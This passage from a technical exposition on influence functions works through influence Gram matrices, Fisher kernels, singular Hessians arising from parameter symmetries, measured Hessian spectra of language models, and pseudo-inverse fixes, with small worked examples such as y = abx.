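For a correct model, the mean of r_i² is σ²(1 − h_i). The average trace is therefore the sum of h_i(1 − h_i), which is p minus the sum of the squared leverages. The gap between the average trace and p approaches zero as all the leverages become small. For the three points, the squared leverages add up to 0.5, so data with σ = 1 would give a trace of 0.5 on average. The actual trace is 0.138 because these points lie closer to the line than they usually would with noise of that size.

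When p equals n in linear regression, the leverages still sum to p, but the model fits every point exactly, so all the gradients are zero and K is the zero matrix. Removing an example may change the model a lot, but the formula predicts no change. The limit of p holds only when the number of examples far exceeds the number of parameters, which is unusual for a large network.

### Which directions count most

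Writing H⁻¹ in terms of its eigenvectors gives

K_ij = Σ_k (g_iᵀv_k)(g_jᵀv_k)/λ_k.

Each term is the product of the two gradients' components along v_k, divided by the curvature in that direction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as a dot product in a distorted space that gives the flattest directions more weight, since a gradient of the same size moves the parameters further in those directions.

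The plain gradient inner product, g_iᵀg_j, leaves out the division by λ_k. These products also form a Gram matrix whose rows sum to zero at a stationary point, and they take much less compute because they need no inverse. But they can differ greatly from K_ij. Suppose two parameters have curvatures 100 and 1, and two examples have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). The gradients are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. After dividing by the curvatures, the two terms of the inner product are 100/100 = 1 and −1/1 = −1, so K_ij is zero and neither example should affect the other. The large component the gradients share lies in a direction where the loss curves so sharply that the parameters barely move.

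Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, compared the two similarities on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used ten sentences stating historical or scientific facts, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and a paraphrase of each. To remove the effect of gradient size, they divided each K_ij by √(K_ii K_jj) and each plain inner product by the lengths of the two gradients. Unrelated sentences generally had higher similarity under the plain inner product, so the paraphrases stood out better when the inverse matrix was included. Klochkov and Liu suggest that steep directions represent general features of language, such as sentence structure, while flat ones represent specific content. They compare the effect to a search engine giving less weight to common words. Twenty sentences are too few to establish that interpretation,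 and Klochkov and Liu used a damped substitute for the Hessian.

"The most weight" refers to weight per unit of gradient. Gradients tend to be small in flat directions, and in a well-specified model the squared component along v_k averages about λ_k/n. The inverse Hessian divides this by λ_k, and summing over n examples gives 1, so every direction contributes equally to the trace. With the plain inner product, a few steep directions dominate the trace.

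In a test by Tsai and colleagues, the inverse Hessian made little difference. They removed up to a tenth of the training images, starting with those each method rated most harmful to a prediction, and measured how much the prediction score rose. Averaged over the amounts removed, and with everything else equal, the influence function kernel scored 3.66 on handwritten digits and the plain kernel of output gradients scored 3.52. On small colour photographs they scored 3.46 and 3.26. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for both image sets. The plain kernel did far better on text, but there the influence version used only the last layer. The models were small neural networks rather than regular models, so the test does not show how much H⁻¹ matters where the theory applies.

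### The Fisher kernel

The Fisher kernel, which Jaakkola and Haussler introduced in 1998, replaces H with the Fisher information matrix. Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, used it to find training examples that account for a set of predictions. If two examples are close under this kernel, small changes to the fitted parameters affect the model's fit to both in similar ways. Many applications drop the matrix and use the plain inner product, but Khanna and colleagues kept the matrix because dropping it significantly affected their results.

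For a well-specified model with plenty of data, the Fisher kernel and K agree up to the factor n. Iba stresses that they can differ considerably when the model is wrong. If we estimate the Fisher matrix from the training gradients, the kernel matrix (divided by n) has entries g_iᵀS⁻¹g_j. Its trace is trace(S⁻¹S), which is p for any data. For the three points it is exactly 1, compared with 0.138 for K. This trace therefore can't reveal misspecification, whereas a trace of K far from p can. When the model is wrong, the Fisher kernel also no longer predicts the effect of removing an example, because the derivation of that prediction produces H.

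### Influence as a kernel

K is defined on pairs of training examples, but we can insert the gradient of any example, including ones the model never saw. The result is a kernel, a function of two inputs that produces a positive semidefinite matrix on any finite list of them. When the model has a single output f, the chain rule splits g_i into the derivative of the loss with respect to f, written a_i, and the gradient of f. Hence

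K_ij = a_i a_j · ∇f(x_i)ᵀH⁻¹∇f(x_j).

The last factor is the influence function kernel of Tsai and colleagues. It measures how strongly the model links two inputs, regardless of their labels. In the regression, its diagonal entries are the leverages, and a_i is minus the residual. The self-influence of (3, 4) is therefore (5/14)² × 9/14, a small squared residual times a large leverage.

Tsai and colleagues also prove that if a method of scoring training examples meets five conditions, its scores must be a kernel multiplied by a number that depends only on the training example. The influence of an example on the output f has this form, with −a_i as the number. One condition is that an example with no effect on itself has no effect on anything else, which holds for K by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The conditions describe what an explanation should look like but do not test it against retraining,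 so the proof does not show that they are the right ones.

### The dual form

Computing K directly means solving equations with a p × p matrix. If the model is linear in its parameters, we can instead use a matrix whose size depends on the amount of data. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) does this for the first-order expansion of a network around starting parameters w₀.

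Stack the gradients of every output on every training example into a matrix J, which has p columns and m rows, where m is the number of outputs times the number of examples. Let training minimise the summed loss plus a penalty ½ρ‖w − w₀‖². The Hessian is then JᵀDJ + ρI, where D contains the second derivatives of the losses with respect to the outputs. Write Θ for the m × m matrix JJᵀ, which researchers call the neural tangent kernel. Multiplying out both sides confirms the identity

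(JᵀDJ + ρI)⁻¹Jᵀ = Jᵀ(DΘ + ρI)⁻¹.

The inverse on the left is p × p and the one on the right is m × m. If a_i now lists the derivatives of example i's loss with respect to all m outputs, then g_i = Jᵀa_i and

K_ij = a_iᵀ Θ(DΘ + ρI)⁻¹ a_j.

The individual parameters no longer appear, so the formula still applies to a network of infinite width if we can compute Θ. Sun and Valaee derive their version by writing each possible parameter change as a linear combination of the rows of J. They show that the coefficients for the removed examples are known in advance. The remaining equations involve only the retained examples, so the problem shrinks as we remove more data. The equivalence requires a loss that is convex in the outputs, a positive ρ, and linearly independent rows of J, which is possible only if p is at least m.

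One of their networks has about 2.9 million parameters and was trained on 2,000 images with ten outputs each, so m is 20,000. In their tests, the dual method was generally faster than the usual one and matched retraining about as well. The advantage disappears with more data. ImageNet has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, so m is about 1.28 billion, far more than the 25 million parameters of ResNet-50, a common network for it.

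The larger restriction is that the model must be linearizable, meaning that it behaves much like its first-order expansion throughout training. Sun and Valaee trained an ordinary network to tell 3s from 8s and found that a strong penalty kept it close to its expansion. With this penalty, both forms of the influence estimate matched retraining better, but test accuracy fell. Sun and Valaee suggest that fine-tuned models may be linearizable because their parameters stay close to where they started, although they did not test this.

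### What we can do with the whole matrix

Treating examples as vectors z_i lets us measure distances between them. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, used low-dimensional approximations of these vectors to sort a model's mistakes by cause. They say that two test examples are wrong for the same reason if the training examples influence them in similar ways. Comparing those influences directly would mean comparing lists with one entry per training example. But if two vectors z and z′ are close, the lists must be close as well, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

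Σ_j (z_jᵀz − z_jᵀz′)² ≤ (trace K) · ‖z − z′‖².

Wang and colleagues therefore ran a standard clustering algorithm on the short vectors, and their method beat earlier ones on two benchmarks for finding groups of errors. The guarantee holds in only one direction, because examples with similar influences can still have distant vectors.

The diagonal of K helps us find outliers, because a large self-influence points to an example that the model fits badly or depends on heavily, or both. The eigenvectors show which examples affect the fit together. Iba fitted a two-parameter distribution to the estimated lifespans of 59 women in ancient Egypt and computed the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a posterior covariance matrix, which approximates K in regular models. Two eigenvalues were large and the rest negligible. The leading eigenvector was concentrated on the few women with the longest lifespans,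 so the fit is sensitive to how much weight they receive.

A Gram matrix can also help choose a small set of representative examples. Khanna and colleagues pick training examples one at a time, favouring those close to the test data and penalising near-duplicates of earlier choices. Ranking examples by influence on a single query would not detect the duplicates, because it does not use the matrix entries that relate training examples to one another.

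### Zero and negative eigenvalues

The Hessians of deep networks have negative eigenvalues, according to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). If no eigenvalue is zero, H⁻¹ still exists, and K remains symmetric and independent of the coordinates. Its rows still sum to zero at a stationary point. But H^(−1/2) is no longer a real matrix, so K need not be a Gram matrix.

For example, let H have eigenvalues 1 and −1 along the two axes, and let two examples have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both self-influences are 1 − 1 = 0, but the influence between the two examples is 1 + 1 = 2, which violates the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An example with gradient (0, 1) has self-influence −1, so the formula predicts that removing it will make the model fit it better. Distances, clusters and outlier scores based on K therefore lose their meaning.

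If an eigenvalue of H is zero, neither H⁻¹ nor K exists. If it is positive but tiny, its term in the sum for K_ij can outweigh all the others, unless the gradients have almost no component along its eigenvector.

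## How non-identifiable parameters make the Hessian singular

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different predictions. The line y = wx is identifiable, because each w gives a different slope. If we write the slope as a product of two parameters, y = abx, the model is no longer identifiable, because the pairs (a, b) = (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, ½) all give y = 2x and so fit any dataset equally well. Neural networks multiply parameters across layers in much the same way, which gives their Hessians many zero eigenvalues.

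### Regular and singular models

The Fisher information matrix I(w) is the average of ggᵀ over data from the model, where g is the gradient of the negative log-likelihood. If the model predicts outputs from inputs, the inputs come from the population and only the outputs come from the model. For any direction u, uᵀI(w)u is the average of (uᵀg)². It is zero only if a small step along u leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged to first order. If the Fisher matrix is positive definite, no such direction exists.

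A regular model has a positive definite Fisher matrix at every parameter value. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) follows the statistician Sumio Watanabe in also requiring a regular model to be identifiable, and calls any other model strictly singular. A model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, a model that predicts the point (cos θ, sin θ) with unit noise has Fisher information 1 everywhere, but it is not identifiable because θ and θ + 2π give the same point. This kind of repetition does not stop us inverting the Hessian, so "singular" here means only that the Fisher matrix fails to be positive definite somewhere.

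Some models are singular only at special parameter values. In a set of lecture slides, Gietelink Oldenziel gives the example y = a·tanh(bx), the simplest three-layer neural network. If either a or b is 0, changing the other has no effect on the output. At all other values, the Fisher matrix is positive definite. By contrast, the model y = abx is singular at every parameter value.

### Why a valley of minima gives a zero eigenvalue

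Suppose a smooth curve w(t) passes through the trained parameters at t = 0 with non-zero velocity u = w′(0), and every point on it is a minimum of the training loss. The gradient is zero all along the curve, so ∇L(w(t)) = 0 for every t. Differentiating at t = 0 gives

Hu = 0.

The tangent u therefore lies in the kernel of H. If the minima form a k-dimensional surface, all its tangent directions lie in the kernel, so H has at least k zero eigenvalues. The result applies whenever the loss stays constant along a curve through a local minimum, because nearby points on the curve are then local minima too.

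We can fit y = abx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4) used earlier. The loss depends only on the product m = ab:

L = 7m² − 17m + 10.5.

It is lowest at m = 17/14, the slope we found for y = wx. The minima therefore form the curve ab = 17/14, and the Hessian at any of them is

H = 14vvᵀ, with v = (b, a).

Multiplying v by H gives 14(a² + b²)v, so one eigenvalue is 14(a² + b²). The other is zero, with eigenvector (a, −b). A small step in that direction raises a and lowers b by the same percentage, which keeps the product ab constant to first order.

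The non-zero eigenvalue depends on where along the valley training ends. It is 34 at a = b ≈ 1.10 and about 1,400 at a = 10, b ≈ 0.12, although both settings give the same model. Adam and colleagues likewise conclude that rescaling a network can make the size of an individual parameter or gradient meaningless on its own.

The loss can still rise along a direction in which the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. If the three outputs had all been 0, the loss would be 7a²b², and its minima would be the two axes, which cross at the origin. The Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix, yet the loss rises as 7t⁴ along the diagonal a = b = t. Murfet and colleagues found signs of such behaviour in a ReLU network with 21 parameters. They estimated that the volume of parameters with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^0.56 as ε falls. It would shrink like ε⁸ if the loss rose quadratically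 away from the set of minima.

### Where networks get their flat directions

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* defines a parameter symmetry as a change of parameters that doesn't change the network's output for any input. A symmetry that can be applied gradually traces out a curve of equivalent networks. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the symmetries of common components. The table includes three of these symmetries and two other cases that occur only at special parameter values. In the table, hidden unit j receives an input x and contributes a_j·ReLU(b_jᵀx + c_j) to the next layer, where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise.

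| Source | Change that leaves every prediction the same | Zero eigenvalues at a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | (a_j, b_j, c_j) → (a_j/α, αb_j, αc_j), for α > 0 | 1 per unit |
| Product of two matrices with h units between them | W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁), for any invertible G | h², if either matrix has rank h |
| Softmax output layer that reads d units | add the same vector s to every output's parameters | d |
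| Inactive unit, with a_j = 0 | any change to b_j and c_j | 1 per incoming connection, plus 1 |
| Duplicate units, with b_1 = b_2 and c_1 = c_2 | (a_1, a_2) → (a_1 + s, a_2 − s) | 1 per outgoing connection |

The ReLU symmetry holds because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for positive α. Differentiating the rescaled parameters with respect to α at α = 1 gives the flat direction (−a_j, b_j, c_j). Murfet and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that a ReLU network's Fisher matrix is singular at every parameter value, as long as some hidden unit has a non-zero incoming weight or bias. But in a stack of layers 1,000 units wide, rescaling gives only about one flat direction per 1,000 parameters.

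Matrix products create more flat directions. In a transformer, each attention head scores pairs of tokens using the product of a query matrix and a transposed key matrix. Multiplying the query matrix on the right by any invertible matrix G, and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of G, leaves this product unchanged. If the query and key matrices have 64 columns, G has 64² = 4,096 entries, which gives 4,096 flat directions per head. Many recent language models rotate the queries and keys according to the tokens' positions before comparing them. The scores then stay the same only if G commutes with the rotations, so fewer directions remain flat.

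Murfet and colleagues tested a Gaussian approximation on a small layer of this kind, the last two matrices of a trained network, with 18 parameters in total. They drew new values for these parameters from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance was the inverse Hessian, and the resulting prediction error was infinite. When they varied only the last matrix, which removes the product symmetry, the error was finite but still at least 200 times that of the trained network, so the singular Hessian was not the only problem with the approximation.

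The softmax function turns scores z_1, z_2, … into probabilities proportional to e^(z_1), e^(z_2), …. Adding the same number to every score multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by their sum. Adding a vector s to the parameters of every output adds the same number to every score, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Inactive and duplicate units create flat directions only at certain parameter values, as y = a·tanh(bx) does at ab = 0. Two duplicate units together contribute (a_1 + a_2)·ReLU(b_1ᵀx + c_1), so only the sum of their outgoing parameters affects the output. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *31 – Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet agrees that networks have non-generic symmetries like these in addition to those built into the architecture. We therefore can't find the Hessian's full kernel from the architecture alone.

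A penalty on large parameters removes some of the flat directions, if we count it as part of the training loss. Adding ½ρ(a² + b²) to the loss for y = abx, with a small positive ρ, leaves only two minima, both with a = b, and raises the Hessian's zero eigenvalue to 2ρ. For a product of matrices, however, rotating the hidden units changes neither the product nor the sum of squares, so h(h − 1)/2 flat directions remain, or 2,016 of the 4,096 in the attention head.

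### Why swapping units gives no zero eigenvalue

We can also reorder the units of a hidden layer without changing the network. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* writes this as

Σ_j a_π(j) σ(b_π(j)ᵀx + c_π(j)) = Σ_j a_j σ(b_jᵀx + c_j),

where π is any reordering and σ is the activation function. The two sides contain the same terms in a different order.

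Swapping two hidden units makes the parameters non-identifiable, but the proof above does not apply because a swap cannot be made gradually. Unless the two units are identical, swapping them moves the parameters to a separate point, and the points in between generally give different networks. A layer of ten units has 10! orderings, so each minimum typically has about 3.6 million copies. Each copy could still be an isolated minimum with an invertible Hessian. The sign change (a, b) → (−a, −b) in y = a·tanh(bx) also makes the parameters non-identifiable without forcing the Hessian to be singular.

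### Directions that are flat only on the training data

A direction can also be flat because of the particular training examples. In the linear model w_1x + w_2x′, if the second feature x′ equals x at all three training points, only the sum w_1 + w_2 affects the training loss. The Hessian then has 14 in all four entries, and its kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −1). But a step along (1, −1) changes the prediction for a new input with x = 3 and x′ = 0.

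At a = b, the loss Hessian of the model y = abx has 17 in all four entries, so its kernel is also spanned by (1, −1). Moving along the valley changes no prediction for any input, because ab stays constant. The Hessian alone can't distinguish this case from one where the direction is flat only on the training data. The difference matters for influence because, in the second case, the loss on a query can change along that direction.

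The linear model is regular if x and x′ vary independently in the population, so its Hessian is singular only because of the training set. The model y = a·tanh(bx) is singular, but its Hessian can be invertible at a minimum where neither parameter is zero. A singular Hessian therefore doesn't imply a singular model, or vice versa, although symmetries such as ReLU rescaling produce both.

Having more parameters than training constraints has a similar effect to the duplicated feature. Let J again be the m × p matrix of output gradients. For squared loss ½ Σ_k r_k², where r_k is the prediction error on output k,

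H = JᵀJ + Σ_k r_k ∇²f_k.

If the network fits every output exactly, the errors r_k are zero and H = JᵀJ. The rank of this matrix is at most m, so at least p − m eigenvalues are zero. Sun and Valaee used a network with 2.9 million parameters and 20,000 training outputs. Its Hessian would have at least 2.88 million zero eigenvalues if the network fitted the data exactly with no penalty.

When the fit is not exact, the second term can add curvature in directions where JᵀJ has none. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (Wang and Hao, 2026) studies this term in biological models. In a model of HIV infection, ignoring it changed the estimated uncertainty of a parameter by more than a factor of ten.

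A typical pretrained language model has far more outputs than parameters, with 3 billion training tokens and thousands of output scores for each. Counting constraints therefore does not imply that the Hessian has any zero eigenvalues. The model's symmetries still create flat directions, but we need measurements to find out how many other directions are nearly flat.

### Measured spectra

We can compute the product of the Hessian H with any vector v without storing H, using about as much compute as a few gradient computations. The Lanczos method starts from a random vector and multiplies by H repeatedly, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After k products, it yields k numbers that approximate the spectrum. Each number represents a group of eigenvalues, whose size the method also estimates. The method finds the largest positive and negative eigenvalues first and needs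 many more steps to resolve the ones near zero.

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reviews early work on the Hessian's eigenvalues, which began with exact calculations on small networks by Sagun and colleagues. Ghorbani and colleagues, among others, later used the Lanczos method on image classifiers and found a bulk of eigenvalues and a few outliers, roughly as many as there were classes.

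Meterez and colleagues applied the method to a 168-million-parameter transformer they had trained on 3 billion tokens. They ran 1,200 steps, far more than the 10 to 20 of earlier work on language models, and computed each product over 10 million tokens. Storing the vectors for one checkpoint took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs. They estimate that the computation resolves eigenvalues up to about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest.

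In many of their runs, the spectrum had a head of large eigenvalues, about as many as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary, or roughly one eigenvalue in 20,000. The corresponding directions lay mostly in the output layer. Beyond the head, the eigenvalues fell gradually, following a power law. They also measured the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the network's own second derivatives and so has no negative eigenvalues. Its k-th eigenvalue fell roughly as k^(−0.96), and the Hessian's as k^(−0.65). The directions in this tail were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to each type's parameter count.

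The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues. After rescaling each parameter as the Adam optimiser does, Meterez and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones in the run with batches of 64 sequences, and significantly larger with batches of 1,024. The negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in one kind of layer, and the team suspects that units that rarely activate cause them. The rescaled eigenvalues describe how Adam moves through the loss landscape, but the influence formula uses the unrescaled Hessian.

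A second measurement also found no gap between curved and flat directions. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) measured the Fisher matrix of each of the 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the language model Pythia-1B at 154 points in training. They counted the directions with curvature above a threshold, using a soft cutoff. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 increased the count about 16-fold over the range they examined, so the number of "flat" directions depends on the threshold. They used strings of brackets rather than ordinary text. They also treated each component separately, so their spectra do not show flat directions that involve several components.

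Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found very large negative eigenvalues in the Hessian of an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, the largest model measured so far. But they ran only ten Lanczos steps, which reveals the extremes of the spectrum and almost nothing about the region near zero. They also computed the loss on short Wikipedia passages, because OpenAI has not released the training data, so the negative eigenvalues do not show that the model was at a saddle point of its training loss.

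Rounding errors are a further difficulty. Granziol and Juarev approximate the Hessian-vector product Hv by moving the parameters a small distance ε in both directions along v and comparing the gradients. On a model with 160 million parameters, the spectrum had clear outliers for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. When ε was ten times smaller or larger than this range, it looked like that of a random matrix.

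### Exactly zero or only small

None of these measurements can establish that an eigenvalue is exactly zero. Even with 1,200 steps, a zero eigenvalue looks the same as a positive one ten million times smaller than the largest. We know some eigenvalues are exactly zero because the symmetries imply it.

Small non-zero eigenvalues often come from the data. In the linear model with two features, changing x′ at the third point from 3 to 3.1 raises the zero eigenvalue to about 0.0017, while the other is 28.6. The Hessian is now invertible, but its inverse has an eigenvalue of about 570. Real data contain many nearly duplicate features like these. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty et al., 2025) shows that the eigenvalues of the input correlations fall off steeply for images, text and sound, and cites earlier work linking this decay to the decay of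 the Hessian's eigenvalues. Physicists call models with such spectra "sloppy".

*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) distinguishes sloppy directions, in which the Fisher information is small but not zero, from "dead" ones, in which it falls to zero as the parameters approach an exact fit. The model y = abx with all outputs equal to 0 has a dead direction at the origin. At a = b = t, the Fisher information along the diagonal, summed over the three points, is 28t². At t = 0.01 it is only 0.0028, and a single measurement there could not distinguish the dead direction from a sloppy one. Shirodkar proposes measuring how fast the Fisher information shrinks as the parameters approach the exact fit.

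Stopping training early can also turn a zero eigenvalue into a small one. If training on the original three points stops at a = b with ab = 1.2, just short of 17/14, the eigenvalues are 33.4 and 0.2. If it overshoots to ab = 1.25, they are 35.5 and −0.5. The Hessian is invertible at both points, but the model is still non-identifiable. The proof that Hu = 0 assumed a zero gradient, and here the nonzero gradient gives the loss a slight curvature along the valley.

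The softmax symmetry is an exception because it shifts the parameters along a straight line from any starting point. The gradient is therefore the same all along the line, even if it is not zero, and Hu = 0 holds exactly at every stage of training. The output layer in the transformer that Meterez and colleagues studied takes input from 1,024 units, so its Hessian always has at least 1,024 eigenvalues that are exactly zero.

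## Which steps of the derivation fail when the Hessian is singular

The derivation of the influence formula relies twice on Assumption 3, that the Hessian H is invertible. The implicit function theorem needs it to guarantee a unique, differentiable solution ŵ(β) near ŵ. After differentiating, we need it again to solve

H · ∂ŵ/∂β_i = −g_i

for the movement of the parameters. Without it, there may be no unique minimiser to follow, the equation may have many solutions or none, and the parameters may respond to a change in weight in a way that has no derivative. These problems differ in how much harm they do, and models with two parameters are enough to show each of them.

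### The range condition

Whatever vector we multiply by H, the result lies in the range of H. So the equation has a solution only if g_i lies in the range, which means that g_i is perpendicular to every direction in the kernel. In that case one solution is −H⁺g_i, where H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of H. It divides by each non-zero eigenvalue, as an ordinary inverse would, and sends the kernel to zero. Adding any vector k from the kernel gives another solution, because Hk = 0. The predicted influence on the observable is then

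−∇φᵀH⁺g_i + ∇φᵀk.

The last term is zero for every k only if ∇φ is also perpendicular to the kernel. A unique answer therefore requires both gradients to lie in the range of H.

| Training gradient g_i | Observable's gradient ∇φ | Influence according to the equation |
|---|---|---|
| in the range | in the range | one value |
| in the range | not in the range | any number, depending on k |
| not in the range | anywhere | no solution |

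Any differentiable path of stationary points through ŵ would satisfy the equation, so when the equation has no solution, no such path exists.

### Exact symmetries

When we fit the model y = abx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4), the minima of the squared loss form the curve ab = 17/14. Giving the third point more weight moves the whole curve. Each point on the old curve then has many new minima close to it, so there is no unique minimiser to follow.

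Suppose training ended at a = b ≈ 1.10. The slope ab has to rise by 0.077 per unit of extra weight on the third point. Raising both parameters at a rate of 0.035 achieves this, and so does raising a alone at 0.069. These two solutions differ by a multiple of (1, −1), which spans the kernel. The movement of the parameters is therefore undefined, but every solution changes the slope, and hence the predictions, by the same amount.

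The pseudo-inverse gives the right influence here. By the chain rule, each example's gradient is its gradient in the model y = wx multiplied by the vector v = (b, a). Since H = 14vvᵀ, the pseudo-inverse is vvᵀ/(14‖v‖⁴), and

g_iᵀH⁺g_j = (gradient of i in y = wx) × (gradient of j in y = wx) / 14.

This equals the influence Gram matrix of y = wx. It is the same everywhere along the valley, even though the non-zero eigenvalue of H varies.

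The argument extends to any continuous symmetry, such as the rescaling of a ReLU unit. Such a symmetry leaves the loss on each example unchanged. Differentiating ℓ_i along a curve of equivalent parameters with tangent u therefore gives uᵀg_i = 0, and the same holds for the query loss. So if the Hessian's kernel contains only symmetry directions, all these gradients lie in its range. Mlodozeniec and colleagues observe the same for symmetries that come from a network's parameterisation.

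However, the observable has to depend only on the network's predictions. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes its activation, so a training example's influence on that activation can depend on the choice of k. In y = abx, the third point's influence on the parameter a could be 0.035, 0.069 or any other number.

Arbel and Mairal proved in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps* (2022) that the pseudo-inverse formula is correct for a broad class of such cases. They study bilevel optimisation, in which an outer problem depends on the solution of an inner one. Influence functions fit this description if the inner problem is training and the outer variables are the example weights. When the inner problem has many solutions, they use a selection map to pick one. The map starts from the old parameters and follows gradient descent in continuous time until it stops.

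The selected point is differentiable if the stationary points for all nearby settings of the outer variables form a smooth surface. The dimension of this surface must equal the number of outer variables plus the dimension of the Hessian's kernel. The minima for the model y = abx meet this condition wherever ab is not zero. Gradient descent from a = b keeps the two parameters equal, so both rise at a rate of 0.035, which is the pseudo-inverse solution.

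### Directions that only the training data leave flat

The linear model y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 is trained on two examples that both have the input (1, 0), with targets 1 and 3. The training loss is lowest at w_1 = 2 for any w_2. The Hessian has 2 and 0 on its diagonal, and its kernel is the w_2-axis. Extra weight on the first example lowers w_1 at a rate of ½ per unit of added weight.

For the query (0, 1), the prediction is w_2, and its gradient (0, 1) lies in the kernel, so w_2 takes every possible value across the minimisers. The training data therefore determine neither the prediction nor how it would change. Determining either requires an additional rule for choosing among the minimisers.

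The pseudo-inverse corresponds to choosing the solution with the smallest norm, as *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) shows for least squares. This leaves w_2 unchanged and gives an influence of 0. Gradient descent gives the same result because the training loss has no gradient along w_2.

However, the influence in this example depends on how we parametrize the model. Suppose we write the same model as y = w_1x_1 + (w_1 + u)x_2, with parameters w_1 and u. It represents the same functions and has the same training loss, but gradient descent now leaves u unchanged, so the coefficient of x_2 changes by the same amount as w_1. The influence of the first example on the query is then −½, and the pseudo-inverse in the new parameters gives the same value. By contrast, when H is invertible, the influence at a stationary point is the same in all coordinates, and in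 y = abx it is the same for every solution of the equation.

The effect of retraining depends on the training algorithm. Mlodozeniec and colleagues differentiated every step of stochastic gradient descent with respect to an example's weight, a method called unrolled differentiation. They proved that, under six assumptions, the accumulated derivative approaches the pseudo-inverse solution plus a vector in the Hessian's kernel. That vector depends on the history of the training run and may never converge. It is zero throughout training for generalised linear models, which include the example above.

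They also measured how much this vector could matter for a neural network that predicts the strength of concrete. The gradient of the observable lay almost entirely in the range of the Hessian, so moving the parameters within the kernel hardly changed the predictions. This is encouraging, but one regression task is not enough to tell how often a language model's output on a query depends on directions in which the training loss is flat.

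Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-differentiate*, analyse a different rule, which picks the minimiser of the training loss that does best on the outer objective. In our terms, this is the minimiser with the lowest query loss. They assume that the minima form a smooth connected surface and that the training loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to it. If the rule always picks a single point, the resulting query loss is differentiable and the pseudo-inverse formula gives its derivative. We can see why from the range condition. At the best point on the surface, moving along the surface does not change the query loss to first order, so the gradient of the query loss has no component in the kernel.

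The derivative can fail to exist when two minimisers tie. In one example from Masiha and colleagues, the minima form a circle of radius r, and the point with the lowest outer objective is at one end of a diameter or the other, depending on the sign of a quantity q. The outer objective at that point is −r|q|, which is not differentiable at q = 0. Masiha and colleagues use their rule to choose how much weight to give different sources of training data, a task where it makes sense to use a validation set. Ordinary training has no access to the query, so the rule does not describe what retraining would do.

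An influence score alone doesn't reveal that a query has this problem. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers scores that replace H with a matrix such as S, the sum of g_ig_iᵀ over the training examples. Every training gradient lies in the range of S by construction, but the gradient of a new query may not. The paper shows that the part of the query's gradient in the kernel of S contributes exactly zero to the score, whether we use a pseudo-inverse or add a multiple of the identity to make the matrix invertible. With the original parameters, the query (0, 1) therefore gets a score of zero from every training example. A query that the training data fully determine would also get a score of zero from an example that doesn't affect it.

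The kernel can be very large. Hu and colleagues used 5,000 training examples in each of their experiments, so the rank of S was at most 5,000 no matter how many parameters the network had.

### Training gradients outside the range

The gradients of the training examples sum to zero at a minimum, but one example's gradient can still have a nonzero component along a flat direction if the components of the other gradients cancel it. When we change that example's weight, these components no longer cancel.

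Arbel and Mairal illustrate the problem with a surface shaped like a Mexican hat, whose minima form a circular trough around a central peak. Suppose two training examples tilt this surface equally in opposite directions, so their tilts cancel in the total loss. Giving one example slightly more weight tilts the surface, so that only the lowest point of the trough remains a minimum and the point opposite becomes a saddle. Parameters that started anywhere else in the trough slide around it to the lowest point. A smaller tilt makes them slide more slowly, but they still travel the same distance.

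The final parameters therefore jump as soon as the weight changes, so they have no derivative with respect to it. At most points of the trough, g_i has a component along the trough and the equation has no solution. The pseudo-inverse still returns a number because it discards that component. At the point opposite the bottom, g_i points straight across the trough, so the equation has a solution, but it describes how the saddle moves. Mlodozeniec and colleagues rule out the case with no solution by assuming that g_i lies in the range of the Hessian at every local minimum. They note that without this assumption, the derivative from unrolled differentiation diverges.

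### Minima that cross

The range condition is not enough to guarantee a derivative. To see this, fit y = abx to two contradictory points, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The training loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)² + ½(1 + ab)² = 1 + a²b².

The minima are the two axes, which cross at the origin. If training ends exactly at the origin, where a = b = 0, both examples have zero gradient and H is the zero matrix. Both gradients lie in the range of H, and its pseudo-inverse is also zero, so the formula gives an influence of 0 for every pair of examples.

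To find the actual response, give point 1 a weight of 1 + ε. The weighted loss depends only on the product ab, and it is lowest at

ab = ε/(2 + ε) ≈ ε/2.

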